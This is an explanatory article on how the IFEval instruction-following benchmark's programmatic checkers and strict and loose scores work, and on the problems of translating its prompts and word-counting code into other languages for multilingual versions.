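# Measuring how well language models follow checkable instructions in different languages

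## What IFEval checks and how it turns a response into a score

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to respond to a written request, called a prompt. Prompts usually set conditions on the response, such as answering in French, staying under 100 words or returning the result as a table. Instruction-following evaluation measures how often a model meets these conditions. Some evaluations use only conditions that a short program can check, following the pattern set by IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which researchers at Google published in November 2023. IFEval's prompts are in English. Later benchmarks apply the same method in dozens of other languages, so researchers can test whether a model that keeps to a word limit in English also does so in Swahili or Japanese. These benchmarks reuse IFEval's instructions, its checking code and its way of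 adding up passes, so they also have its faults.

### Why a program does the grading

Many instructions have no agreed standard for what counts as obeying them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023), which introduced IFEval, gives as examples a request to "write with a funny tone" and a request for detailed reasoning that does not overexplain. Two careful readers could disagree about almost any response to either. Human raters are also slow and expensive, and a second panel may reach different verdicts from the first. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response, is much faster, but the quality of the score depends on the quality of the judge, and LLM judges have biases.

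IFEval avoids the need for human raters or judge models by excluding most instructions and keeping only verifiable ones, which a simple, deterministic program can check. For example, "Mention the keyword AI at least three times" is verifiable because a program can count how often the keyword appears. The program that decides whether a response followed one such instruction is called a checker. Deterministic means that the same response always gets the same verdict, so a laboratory that reruns the grading on saved responses should get exactly the same score. Anyone who disputes a verdict can also read the rule that produced it, which isn't possible with a human rater or a judge model.

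IFEval's checks take almost no compute, so developers can run them as often as they like, even during training. For example, PyTorch's *IfEvalScorer*, part of a software library for training models by trial and error, turns the checks into a reward.

IFEval checks only a narrow part of a response. One of the prompts that Zhou and colleagues print asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives a man's name, London and 1876. The checker only counts the words, so the response would have passed even with the wrong name or year.

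Checking also involves judgement calls. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are fully verifiable, because there are always edge cases. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose a model ends the email with those words but puts the last five in bold, which in markdown (a plain-text notation for formatting) means wrapping them in asterisks. A person would say the model followed the instruction, but a program that compares characters would fail the response because it ends with two asterisks. Failing a response that followed the instruction is a false rejection, and passing one that did not is a false acceptance. Much of IFEval's scoring is designed to trade one of these errors against the other.

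### The instructions and the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of verifiable instruction, in nine groups.

| Group | Number of types | An instruction from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the entire response in a named language |
| Length constraints | 4 | Answer in at least a set number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that begins with a given marker |
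| Detectable format | 6 | Give exactly five bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Change cases | 3 | Write everything in English and in capital letters |
| Start with / end with | 2 | Finish with one exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Some of the 25 instruction types are things people ask for in practice. Word limits and required keywords turn up in ordinary office work, and programmers often ask for output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Others exist mainly because they are easy to check, such as the instruction to give two different responses separated by six asterisks. Zhou and colleagues say they chose instructions that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications. A score is therefore an average over a mixture of instructions that the designers picked, not over a sample of what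 users want.

IFEval is an English benchmark, but its language group contains a few cross-lingual instructions, meaning prompts in one language that ask for an answer in another. For example, an English prompt may require an answer entirely in Hindi.

Each type comes with adjustable parts (450 to 500 words in one prompt, 350 to 400 in the next) and with several phrasings. To build prompts from them, the obvious method is to take a base request such as "write an essay" and append a few instructions at random. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with that. Random instructions can contradict each other, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit arrives in the same sentence, a high score might only mean that the model is good with that sentence. They worked in four steps instead:

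1. They generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly chosen instructions to each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a few worked examples and then does the same task on new material, to find illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt, so that the wording varied.
4. They read and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one by one.

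The resulting 541 prompts contain 834 instructions, or about one and a half per prompt. Language models helped write the test, but they don't score the responses. The hand edit in step four is important because rephrasing can easily change what an instruction requires while the checker still tests for the original requirement. Translating the prompts carries the same risk.

### How the English checkers decide

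For each type of instruction the code holds a function that takes a response and returns one of two values:

$$\text{followed}(\text{response}, \text{instruction}) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$$

IFEval gives no partial credit for an instruction. A 299-word response fails a 300-word minimum, just as a ten-word response does. An empty response fails every instruction. Without this rule, a model could satisfy "use no commas" by returning nothing.

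The rules inside these functions are fairly simple, and much of the score depends on them. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, hosts a copy of the version used in the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source suite that runs many benchmarks.

The checker counts each unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores as one word. Punctuation separates words, so "don't" counts as two words, "don" and "t", and "state-of-the-art" counts as four. This hardly matters for a limit of several hundred words, though it can change whether a response close to the limit passes. The rule also relies on spaces between words, which Thai, for example, does not have. The code supports only two relations for word limits, "less than" and "at least". The paper's list of instructions also includes "around" a number of words, but the code has no test for that.

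Counting sentences is more complicated, because a full stop may end a sentence or only mark an abbreviation. The checker uses Punkt, an existing sentence splitter, with its English settings. Punkt looks for closing punctuation, so it can count a list of ten items with no full stops as a single sentence. A model that answers "write at least 25 sentences" with a long list may therefore fail the check.

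IFEval's keyword checkers match words differently depending on the instruction. When the instruction is to include a keyword, the checker searches for that string of letters anywhere in the response, ignoring capitals, so "party" satisfies a demand for "art". When the instruction is to avoid a word, the checker looks only for the whole word. In one of the tests that Google Research published with the checkers, a paragraph about the "Generative Pre-trained Transformer" passes although "gene" and "transform" are forbidden. Both rules make a response more likely to pass. A third instruction, to use a word fewer than a set number of times, has a checker that makes a response more likely to fail, because it also counts the string inside longer words. A response limited to one use of "cat" fails if it contains both "cat" and "category".

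The letter frequency checker also ignores capitalization and handles only the letters a to z. If it is given any other character, the code silently picks a random English letter and tests for that instead. This would be harmless in English, but a check for a Russian letter would test for the wrong one.

IFEval's all-capitals instruction asks for both English and capital letters. In Google Research's tests, a sentence entirely in capitals, with exclamation marks, passes, while "Every Word Is Capitalized." fails.

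The checker identifies the language of a response with langdetect, a free program that returns its best guess at a single language. The response passes if the guess matches the language in the instruction. In Google Research's tests, a Spanish sentence about breakfast at McDonald's passes as Spanish despite the foreign name. The instruction allows no other language, but a single guess for the whole text cannot enforce that. A long French answer with one English sentence in it will most likely be identified as French. If langdetect cannot make a guess, as may happen with a response made up of digits, the code records a pass. An instruction can name any of 30 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Finnish but not Chinese.

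The format checkers are lenient in some ways and strict in others, and it is hard to predict which without reading the code. The closing-phrase checker ignores capitalization and strips any quotation marks from the ends of the response before comparing. The JSON checker first removes the markdown marks that models often put around code. The bullet-point checker accepts lines that start with a hyphen, though the instruction shows only asterisks. It therefore also counts a horizontal rule typed as three hyphens as a bullet, so a response with five bullets followed by such a rule fails an instruction to give exactly five.

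Other checkers are lenient by design. One instruction asks for an answer from a fixed set of options, such as "My answer is no." The checker passes any response that contains one of the options, and a test confirms that a response passes even when it continues for two more sentences. A response containing both "My answer is no." and "My answer is yes." would also pass. The postscript checker accepts text after the postscript, even though the instruction asks for the postscript at the end, and the title checker accepts a title on the last line.

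IFEval's checkers are deterministic, so they give the same result for the same response every time, but they test a rule in the code that only approximates the instruction in the prompt. In English, the rule and the instruction mostly seem to match, judging from a reading of the rules. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison between the checkers' results and human judgments, so the paper doesn't show how often the checkers wrongly pass or wrongly fail a response.

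### Strict and loose scores

The strict score comes from checking the response exactly as the model wrote it. Because of cases like the bold postscript, Zhou and colleagues added a second, loose score. It rests on three changes to the response:

- delete markdown's marks for bold and italic type
- delete the first line, in case it is a preamble such as "Sure, here it is:"
- delete the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

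Each change can be on or off, which gives two times two times two, or eight, versions of every response. One of the eight is the original with nothing changed. If $t_1, \dots, t_8$ stand for the eight combinations, the loose rule is

$$\text{followed}_{\text{loose}}(r, i) = \text{true if followed}(t_k(r), i) = \text{true for at least one } k.$$

A loose score is never lower than the strict one, since the original response is always among the versions checked. Loose scoring also removes false rejections. Once the asterisks are removed, the email ends in "P.S. I do like the cake" and passes.

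The loose score also passes some responses that break the instruction, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The scoring script from Google Research treats everything up to the next line break as a "line", which in most model output is a whole paragraph. Suppose the instruction is to write fewer than 500 words and the model writes 560, with an opening paragraph of 50 words and a closing one of 45. Removing those two paragraphs leaves 465 words, and the loose score records a pass. Trimming never adds words, so this leniency helps models with maximum lengths but not minimum lengths.

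The script removes bold and italic marks by deleting every asterisk in the response, including those that mark bullet points. Suppose a model is told to give exactly three bullets but gives five, three marked with hyphens and two with asterisks. The strict check counts five and fails the response. Once the asterisks are deleted, only three bullets remain, and the response passes.

The loose score is higher than the strict score, but it is not a true upper bound on instruction-following, because some responses that follow the instruction are rejected in all eight versions. For example, a horizontal rule counted as a bullet still causes a false rejection unless it is on the first or last line. A comment in the script calls the loose test "an upper bound", but Zhou and colleagues are more careful in the paper and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

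### Four accuracies

IFEval adds up the verdicts in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of the 834 instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of the 541 prompts in which it followed every instruction. Either can use strict or loose verdicts, which makes four accuracies in all.

Prompt-level accuracy is the stricter measure. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will satisfy 90% of prompts with one instruction, 81% of prompts with two and 73% of prompts with three. Prompt-level accuracy therefore depends on the number of instructions per prompt as well as on the model. A benchmark that drops instructions because they make no sense in another language will tend to show higher prompt-level scores simply because its prompts contain fewer instructions. Instruction-level accuracy avoids this problem,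 but it gives a prompt with three instructions three times the weight of a prompt with one. It also gives partial credit for responses a user might reject, such as 300 words with commas when the user needed 300 words without them.

A real prompt shows how the four scores can differ. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of model tests, includes a prompt with three instructions: write at least 300 words, use no commas, and highlight at least three sections with asterisks. A response might open with the eight-word line "Sure, here is the summary you asked for:" and continue with 310 more words that include three highlighted sections and no commas, for a total of 318 words.

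| Instruction | Strict verdict | Loose verdict | A version that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | pass (318 words) | pass | the original |
| No commas | fail (one, after "Sure") | pass | first line deleted |
| At least three highlighted sections | pass | pass | the original |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | |

A single comma in a pleasantry makes the difference between zero and full marks at the prompt level. Whether the strict check was wrong to reject the response depends on whether the pleasantry counts as part of it. The wording of the no-commas instruction ("in your entire response") suggests that it does, but a user who meant to paste the summary into a document would probably not care about the comma.

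If the main text were shortened to 296 words and the rest stayed the same, the response would have 304 words and one comma. Removing the opening line would remove the comma but leave too few words. No single version satisfies both instructions, yet the loose score is still three out of three, because the script tests each instruction separately and counts it as followed if any version passes. This looks like a flaw in loose prompt-level accuracy in particular, which readers could take to mean that some lightly trimmed version of the response does everything the prompt asked.

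### The 2023 scores

Zhou and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S, the small version of PaLM 2. They collected PaLM 2 S's responses in August 2023 and GPT-4's in November. The paper gives percentages, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.9% (416 of 541) | 43.1% (233 of 541) |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.3% (429 of 541) | 47.0% (254 of 541) |
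| Instruction-level strict | 83.6% (697 of 834) | 55.8% (465 of 834) |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.4% (712 of 834) | 59.1% (493 of 834) |

Both models in the table are long out of date, and even at the time Zhou and colleagues warned against comparing them directly, because they differ so much in size. The table still shows how the four accuracies behave on real responses.

Loose scoring added 13 prompts to GPT-4's total and 21 to PaLM 2 S's. Some of these will be correct responses that strict scoring rejected over formatting, such as a bold postscript, and others will be over-long answers that passed only because loose scoring removed a paragraph. The proportion can't be known without a person reading the responses, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the loose figure. GPT-4's failures were mostly near misses by the benchmark's standard. It missed 137 instructions across 125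 prompts, so at least 113 of those prompts failed on only one instruction, though many of them will have contained only one.

The choice between prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy affects the score more than the choice between strict and loose. For PaLM 2 S, the lowest and highest of the four figures are 16 points apart, even though all four are calculated from the same responses. Yet people often quote "the IFEval score" as if there were only one. EvalScope's *IFEval*, the documentation of another open-source version, treats prompt-level strict accuracy as the primary figure, while Inspect Evals averages prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. An English score from one suite and a Korean score from the other could therefore differ by several points even if the language made no difference.

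## How the prompts are carried into other languages

IFEval stores each prompt with a short record for the checkers, which lists the types of instruction in the prompt and their settings, such as which word to look for and how often it should appear. Most of the checkers never read the prompt. In English, the prompt and the record contain the same keyword. Translators have to change both in the same way, or the checkers will test responses against instructions that differ from those in the prompt.

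### Where a translated prompt and its checker come apart

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a version of IFEval in 30 languages, mentions an instruction to use the word "sneaker" at least ten times. Spanish words for a sneaker include "zapatilla" and "tenis". If the translated prompt uses "zapatilla" but the checker looks for "tenis", a model that writes "zapatilla" ten times follows the instruction but fails, which is a false rejection. If the instruction forbids the word instead, a model can write "zapatilla" and still pass, because the checker only looks for "tenis". Bad translation can therefore make a model look worse or better, depending on the benchmark's mix of instructions.

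There are two simple ways to fill in the record, and both can go wrong. The first is to translate the keyword by itself, which removes its context. In *IndicIFEval*, a benchmark for 14 South Asian languages, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that "cook" on its own was translated as the word for a chef, so they changed the English to "cooking". The second is to find the keyword in the finished translation, which isn't easy because nothing in the text marks it. Jayakumar and colleagues thought language models too unreliable to do this in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on.

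Translation can also turn two keywords into the same word. One IFEval prompt requires a haiku about moms that contains both "mom" and "mother". The Hindi translation used the same word for both, so the prompt listed one keyword twice and became easier. If the instruction were to use one of the words more often than the other, the same translation would make the task impossible.

Some words in a prompt must stay untranslated. If an English prompt asks for an answer in German that avoids the word "Flughafen" (airport), the Hindi version must also forbid "Flughafen". If it forbids the Hindi word for airport instead, nearly any German answer will meet the requirement. Jayakumar and colleagues give a real example, in which the English prompt asks for a German translation of a Chinese sentence about the weather, without the word "heute" (today). The translation program turned both the Chinese sentence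 and "heute" into Hindi.

Prompts about capital letters often assume that the answer will be in English, since models usually answer in the language of the prompt. A Hindi translation will usually get a Hindi answer, and the Hindi script has no capitals. Jayakumar and colleagues put "Respond in English." in front of such prompts before translating them. The instruction can then still be followed, but it becomes a cross-lingual instruction, which the English original was not. Zeng and colleagues changed the capitalization requirement itself for languages such as Chinese, so there the test differs from the English one in another way. The request for an English answer is also easy to lose in translation. The English gloss of one Malay prompt in their paper includes "Please answer in English", but the Malay text beside it has no such sentence.

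Translation can also cause errors unrelated to keywords. In one prompt, the model must end with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and write nothing after the word "with". The Hindi version of that question ends in a verb and doesn't contain the word for "with". Translation programs also sometimes drop the instruction. Given a request to summarize a passage on quantum entanglement in fewer than four sentences, one program returned a Hindi version of the passage without the request. The checker would still have counted the sentences in the model's response, although the translated prompt no longer set a limit.

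### Translating the keywords first

Jayakumar and colleagues designed the translated half of their benchmark, IndicIFEval-Trans, mainly to keep the keywords consistent. They worked in six steps:

1. They read all 541 English prompts and repaired what they could. They moved some settings to India (the President of the United States became the Prime Minister of India), added "Respond in English." where needed, and replaced terms that translate badly. They dropped the prompts that were too much trouble, which left 490.
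2. They translated each keyword on its own. A script then looked for prompts in which two keywords had become the same word, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, suggested a substitute with the same meaning.
3. They put the translated keywords back into the English prompts. At this stage a prompt is English with a few words of, say, Tamil in it.
4. They translated the whole mixed prompt with Sarvam-Translate, an open model for Indian languages, and restored any words that had to stay in German or another language.
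5. They used regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, to check that the keywords had survived the second translation. Where one had not, they inserted it by hand.
6. A native speaker of each language reviewed the results.

The program chooses the keyword before the translated sentence is written, so the same string can go into both the prompt and the checker. The weakness is that the program still chooses the keyword without seeing the sentence.

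Native speakers reviewed 200 keyword items in each language. They corrected 5 each in Malayalam and Urdu, 58 in Nepali and 61 in Sanskrit. Over all 14 languages they corrected 368 of 2,800, or 13%, which is a lot for a procedure built around getting keywords right. Without these corrections, 13% of verdicts would not necessarily have been wrong. If the prompt and the record share a badly chosen word, the model can still use it and pass, even though the prompt is strange.

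The reviewers could accept or drop a prompt, but they rewrote only the keywords. They left small grammatical mistakes uncorrected if the meaning was clear. Each language had only one reviewer, so nobody knows how often two native speakers would have agreed. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) gave the reviewers of their translated IFEval more freedom. Reviewers had to confirm that every instruction listed in the record was valid and meaningful in the target language, and could correct small errors directly in the prompt. This saves prompts that a stricter rule would discard. But if a reviewer improves a keyword in the prompt without updating the record, the two again fail to match.

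On average, a language kept 473 of its 490 prompts after review. Comparing languages item by item requires parallel prompts, the same ones in every language, and only 321 prompts were correct in all 14. The reviewers' 239 rejections fell on 169 different prompts, so an average of about 17 rejections per language removed about a third of the set. Each further language would probably shrink it more. The remaining 321 prompts are 59% of the original benchmark, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of it, since the prompts that dropped out were ones that somebody found hard to translate.

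### Changing the setting as well as the language

Marco-Bench-MIF puts more effort into localisation, which means changing names, settings and constraints so that a prompt makes sense in the target language and culture. Zeng and colleagues first translated the prompts with Google Translate. Professional translators checked the output against the English and corrected it. The team used language models to look for remaining errors, then localised the prompts in three ways.

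- *Lexical substitution* replaces names, places and other culture-specific terms and leaves the instructions where they are.
- *Topical transposition* moves the whole request to a familiar setting.
- *Pragmatic restructuring* rewrites the request in the way that speakers of the language would normally put it.

For example, Zeng and colleagues turn a prompt for a story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving into one about a child celebrating Diwali. In the Indian version, the story must also include lighting lamps and sharing sweets, which have no counterpart in the American version. Both prompts could carry the same checkable instructions, but the model has to write a different story, in which a given keyword or word limit may be easier or harder to fit. Localisation always reduces the parallelism that makes scores comparable. Small substitutions probably reduce it very little, and new topics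 reduce it more.

Language models did much of this rewriting, using ten cultural themes such as food, crafts and landscape. Three models then evaluated each result, and a person re-evaluated any that at least two of them rejected.

Zeng and colleagues localised the whole benchmark into only five of the 29 languages other than English (Arabic, Chinese, Malay, Spanish and Yoruba), and also made a machine-translated version for each of the five. For the other 24, they fully localised only the prompts with a single instruction about form or structure, of which the English set has 109, and took samples from some of the other groups of prompts.

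The last stage was a search for defects that translation tends to produce. Automated searches covered six likely problem areas, including keywords, closing phrases, postscripts and text that the model must repeat. Zeng and colleagues also had one language model answer the prompts and another sort the failures into three causes: a limit of the model, a faulty prompt or a faulty checker. People then reviewed the flagged cases. This is a sensible way to find false rejections, but it is much less likely to find false acceptances. Because the second model sorts only failures, the resulting repairs will tend to raise scores.

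### Translating questions and instructions separately

In *MAXIFE*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by not translating IFEval. They surveyed 31 people about what they ask language models to do and which instructions the models get wrong, then built two lists from the answers. One has 795 questions, most of which language models wrote as variations on the survey answers. The other has 47 instructions. A program can check 32 of them, and an LLM judge grades the rest. Eighteen of the 47 are templates with slots in curly brackets, for example for a required word and the number of times it must appear.

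GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. Human translators translated all 47 instructions, working from the Chinese and English versions side by side, and were told to leave quotation marks and everything in curly brackets unchanged. Liu and colleagues then combined each question with one to three instructions in every language. This produced 795 parallel prompts, containing 1,667 instructions in total, in each of 23 languages.

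This division of labour makes sense because a clumsy instruction can spoil every prompt that uses it, while a clumsy question does little harm, since the checkers ignore it. Forty-seven sentences are also few enough for a person to translate carefully. The slots help too, because a program can put the same word into the prompt and into the checker's settings. But the translators' rules cover only the templates, and somebody still has to translate the words that fill the slots without a sentence around them.

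Human translation doesn't guarantee equivalent instructions either. In one published English template, the instruction is to enclose the entire response in double quotes. The Malay version says to use quotation marks throughout the response, which could reasonably mean including many quotations. However, the checker only tests whether the response begins and ends with quotation marks.

Another template asks for references numbered from 0, and the checker gives no points unless the references are numbers in square brackets. The Zulu template specifies this format, but the English and Malay templates don't. Liu and colleagues put the dataset through three rounds of review, the last of which compared the language versions for equivalent meaning, but these differences remained. They matter more than an error in a single IFEval prompt would, because each template is used in many prompts.

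### Quicker translations

Teams that want to test their own model in one or two languages usually put much less work into translating the prompts. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, needed a Finnish test for a model that handles only Finnish and English, so they translated IFEval with DeepL, a commercial translation service. They dropped the 31 prompts that ask for an answer in some other language, leaving 510. They don't mention having native speakers review the Finnish.

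Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, produced a Basque version of IFEval with GPT-4o. Native speakers then revised it by hand and adapted the items that didn't carry over, and the team changed the checkers' records and code to match. The team wanted to compare Basque with Catalan, Spanish and Galician. Human-corrected translations already existed for Catalan and Spanish, so they added a Galician one, which a colleague corrected by hand. Separate translations of a benchmark may not be parallel, even when each is good. These versions differed in the instructions that name a response language, so the team excluded that type, about 5% of the items.

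A third way to save effort is to translate fewer prompts. Alibaba's Qwen team used 100 items per language for its Qwen2.5 models. A set that small is quick to check by hand, but the scores are imprecise. If a model passes 80 of 100 items, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points, so only large differences between languages would be detectable.

### Starting from text in the language

Some instructions sound unnatural in another language even when they are translated carefully. "Start the response with this word" is reasonable in English, but the word order of many Indic languages can make it awkward or ungrammatical. A translated keyword may also be a word that speakers would rarely use in that context. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English benchmark for models that also process images, concludes that translating English prompts and reusing English checkers is not enough. It records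 which languages each type of instruction suits and rejects unsuitable combinations before generating any prompts.

Jayakumar and colleagues built the second half of their benchmark, IndicIFEval-Ground, from Sangraha, a large collection of text in Indian languages. They picked about 30 keywords per language using a standard statistic that favours words characteristic of particular texts, then searched the collection for passages that already met some condition, such as containing a keyword exactly twice or having five sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro received each passage with its condition and wrote a prompt that could plausibly have led to that passage. One Odia prompt, for instance, is a request to describe the founding of a revenue board in Cuttack in 1948 and use the Odia word for "remained" exactly twice.

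One advantage of the method over translation is that somebody has already written a text that meets the condition, so ordinary prose can meet it. But the method covers only the six instruction types that had caused the most trouble in translation: requirements to include, avoid or repeat a keyword, and requirements on the number of paragraphs, the number of sentences and the first word.

Native speakers accepted 84% of these prompts in review, compared with 97% of the translated ones. Acceptance ranged from 59% in Assamese to 99% in Punjabi. Each language had one reviewer, so it's hard to tell how much of this spread comes from the quality of the prompts and how much from the strictness of the reviewer.

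The larger drawback is that Ground scores can't be compared across languages. The Ground prompts have no English version, so nobody can use them to calculate a language gap (a model's score in English minus its score in another language). Each Indic language also has its own prompts on its own topics. If a model scores five points higher in Hindi than in Bengali, it may be better at Hindi, or the Hindi prompts may be easier. Jayakumar and colleagues warn against both comparisons. Ground scores can still rank models within one language, on requests closer to those a speaker might make.

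### Do machine-translated prompts understate accuracy?

Careful translation and localisation take a lot of work. The usual evidence that they are worth it comes from Zeng and colleagues, who report in their abstract that machine-translated data "underestimates accuracy by 7-22%" compared with localised data. Jayakumar and colleagues repeat the figure and attribute the gap largely to hidden English conditions such as capitalization.

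Zeng and colleagues ran 25 models on both versions of the benchmark in the five languages that have two. The table gives the average accuracies, in per cent, from the paper's appendix. The gaps, in percentage points, are calculated from these averages, and a positive gap means the models did better on the localised prompts.

| Language | Prompt-level, localised | Prompt-level, machine-translated | Gap | Instruction-level, localised | Instruction-level, machine-translated | Gap |
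|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.29 | 48.77 | +2.52 | 72.82 | 70.97 | +1.85 |
| Chinese | 55.24 | 53.60 | +1.64 | 76.34 | 74.86 | +1.48 |
| Malay | 56.31 | 57.36 | −1.05 | 67.10 | 68.09 | −0.99 |
| Spanish | 63.27 | 64.58 | −1.31 | 81.42 | 73.66 | +7.76 |
| Yoruba | 22.13 | 19.77 | +2.36 | 36.27 | 34.19 | +2.08 |

Nine of the ten gaps are below three points, and three are negative. The paper's chart of this experiment combines prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, and combining the table's averages the same way gives gaps between −1.0 and +3.2 points. Even if "7–22%" is read as a relative difference, only two of the ten comparisons fall in that range. The Yoruba prompt-level score falls by 11% and the Spanish instruction-level score by 10%, but the other eight scores fall by less than 6% or rise.

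The one large average gap, eight points for Spanish instructions, is probably not an effect of translation. A prompt fails only if the model misses at least one of its instructions, so there must be at least as many missed instructions as failed prompts. On the localised Spanish prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 18.15% of prompts but missed only 7.8% of instructions, so the prompts must average at least 18.15 ÷ 7.8, or about 2.3, instructions each. On the machine-translated Spanish prompts the figures are 18.5% and 12.65%, which requires an average of only about 1.5, the same as in the English IFEval. Either the localised Spanish set has many more instructions per prompt than the machine-translated one, or Zeng and colleagues scored the two differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of translation.

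Individual models vary more than the averages. Zeng and colleagues highlight a case in Yoruba where machine translation understated a model's performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.45% on localised prompts and 48.35% on machine-translated ones, a gap of 7.1 points. But GPT-4o scored 5.1 points higher on the same machine-translated prompts than on the localised ones. If poor translation had made many of the Yoruba prompts impossible to follow, both models should have scored lower on the machine-translated set.

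Models scored higher on the machine-translated version in 47 of the 125 prompt-level comparisons (25 models in five languages). They scored higher on the localised version by seven points or more in only six. Two of those six are for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, whose Yoruba scores match to the second decimal although their Spanish scores are far apart, so one model's responses may have been counted twice. No gap for any model at either level reaches 22 points, and the largest, 17.05, comes from the doubtful Spanish instruction scores.

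The paper's commentary isn't consistent with these tables. It says most models do better on localised data in all languages, which is wrong for Spanish and Malay at the prompt level, and at one point it says that machine-translated benchmarks *overestimate* ability in complex cases.

In some languages, models tended to score slightly higher on localised prompts than on machine-translated ones. In Arabic, 22 of the 25 models did so at the prompt level, and in Chinese 19 did. If each set has 541 prompts, an average gain of 2.5 points is about 14 prompts, and repairing that many mismatched keywords or lost instructions could account for the whole gain. In Spanish and Malay, most models did slightly better on the machine translation. So there is no good reason to add 7 to 22 points to a score from a machine-translated benchmark, and whether a correction should raise or lower the score depends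 on the language.

The experiment also can't show which part of the extra work helped. The localised prompts differ from the machine-translated ones in topics and phrasing, and possibly in how thoroughly Zeng and colleagues searched them for false rejections. A third version that corrected the translation errors but kept the American settings would separate the benefit of accurate translation from that of localisation.

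## How the checking code has to change

Even when a prompt and its record match, a checker written for English can give the wrong result for a response in another language. Some of IFEval's checkers need no changes. JSON syntax doesn't depend on the language of the text inside it, so Liu and colleagues use one JSON rule for all 23 languages in MAXIFE. Most of the other checkers depend on a language's conventions for writing words, sentences, quotations or capital letters.

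### Words

IFEval's word counter, written in Python, uses the pattern `\w+` to find runs of letters, digits and underscores, and counts each run as a word. Python identifies letters by the categories that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Unicode puts Hindi's vowel signs in a separate category, called marks, because people write them attached to a consonant. The pattern doesn't match marks, so a vowel sign in the middle of a word splits it in two. The checker counts हिन्दी ("Hindi") as three words because a vowel sign follows the first consonant and a joining sign, also a mark, follows the second.

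Chinese and Japanese have the opposite problem. They are written without spaces between words, so the pattern matches everything up to the next punctuation mark and counts a whole clause as one word.

| Text | Meaning | Words by `\w+` | Words by a reader's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| हिन्दी | Hindi | 3 | 1 |
| मैं हिन्दी बोलता हूँ | I speak Hindi | 7 | 4 |
| 今天天气很好 | The weather is very good today (Chinese) | 1 | 4 |
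| ẹ̀kọ́ | lesson (Yoruba) | 2 | 1 |

The code counts seven words in the Hindi sentence instead of four. At that rate, a 175-word response would pass "at least 300 words" (a false acceptance), and a 200-word response would fail "fewer than 300 words" (a false rejection). In Chinese, a response would need about 300 clauses to pass "at least 300 words", while almost any response would pass "fewer than 300 words".

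The Yoruba example shows that languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have this problem. Unicode has a single character for many accented letters, such as é, but none for a Yoruba vowel with both a dot below and a tone accent. The accent is therefore a separate mark, which splits the word.

Benchmark developers have fixed the word counter in several ways. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced the English tools with the Indic NLP Library, a set of programs for South Asian scripts, which keeps vowel signs attached to their consonants. The library's basic word splitter returns punctuation marks as separate items, so the checker must discard them before counting.

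Liu and colleagues use three methods to count words. They split on spaces in languages such as English, French and Malay, count characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and use ranges of Unicode characters for scripts such as Tamil, Telugu and Devanagari (the script of Hindi). The Devanagari range includes the vowel signs, but also the danda (।), the stroke that ends a Hindi sentence. A danda with a space on each side will count as a word unless the rule excludes it.

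Counting characters is exact, and Chinese and Japanese writers usually state lengths that way. But replacing a word count with the same number of characters makes the required text shorter. One of MAXIFE's prompts asks for 60 to 80 words. Chinese words average roughly one and a half characters, so 60 to 80 characters is only about 40 to 53 words. The switch also makes the required text much shorter in Korean, where it wasn't necessary because Korean puts spaces between words.

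Another option is a segmenter, a program that estimates where words begin and end. NVIDIA's *utils.text_utils*, a set of text-processing functions, uses outside libraries to split Chinese and Japanese and splits every other language on spaces. But some segmenters count 中华人民共和国 (People's Republic of China) as one word and others as three, so the score can depend on which segmenter the benchmark uses.

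The simplest fix is to drop the instruction. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) removed word counts from the Japanese part of *M-IFEval*, their benchmark in French, Spanish and Japanese. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. Dropping the instruction avoids wrong verdicts, but the Japanese score then covers a different mix of instructions from the French one.

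A word limit isn't equally demanding in every language, even when the code counts words correctly. The Turkish for "in our houses" is the single word "evlerimizde", so 300 Turkish words usually hold more content than 300 English ones.

MAXIFE softens the effect of small miscounts by giving partial credit. If a response misses a word limit by a fraction $R$ of that limit, its score is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 20R^2).$$

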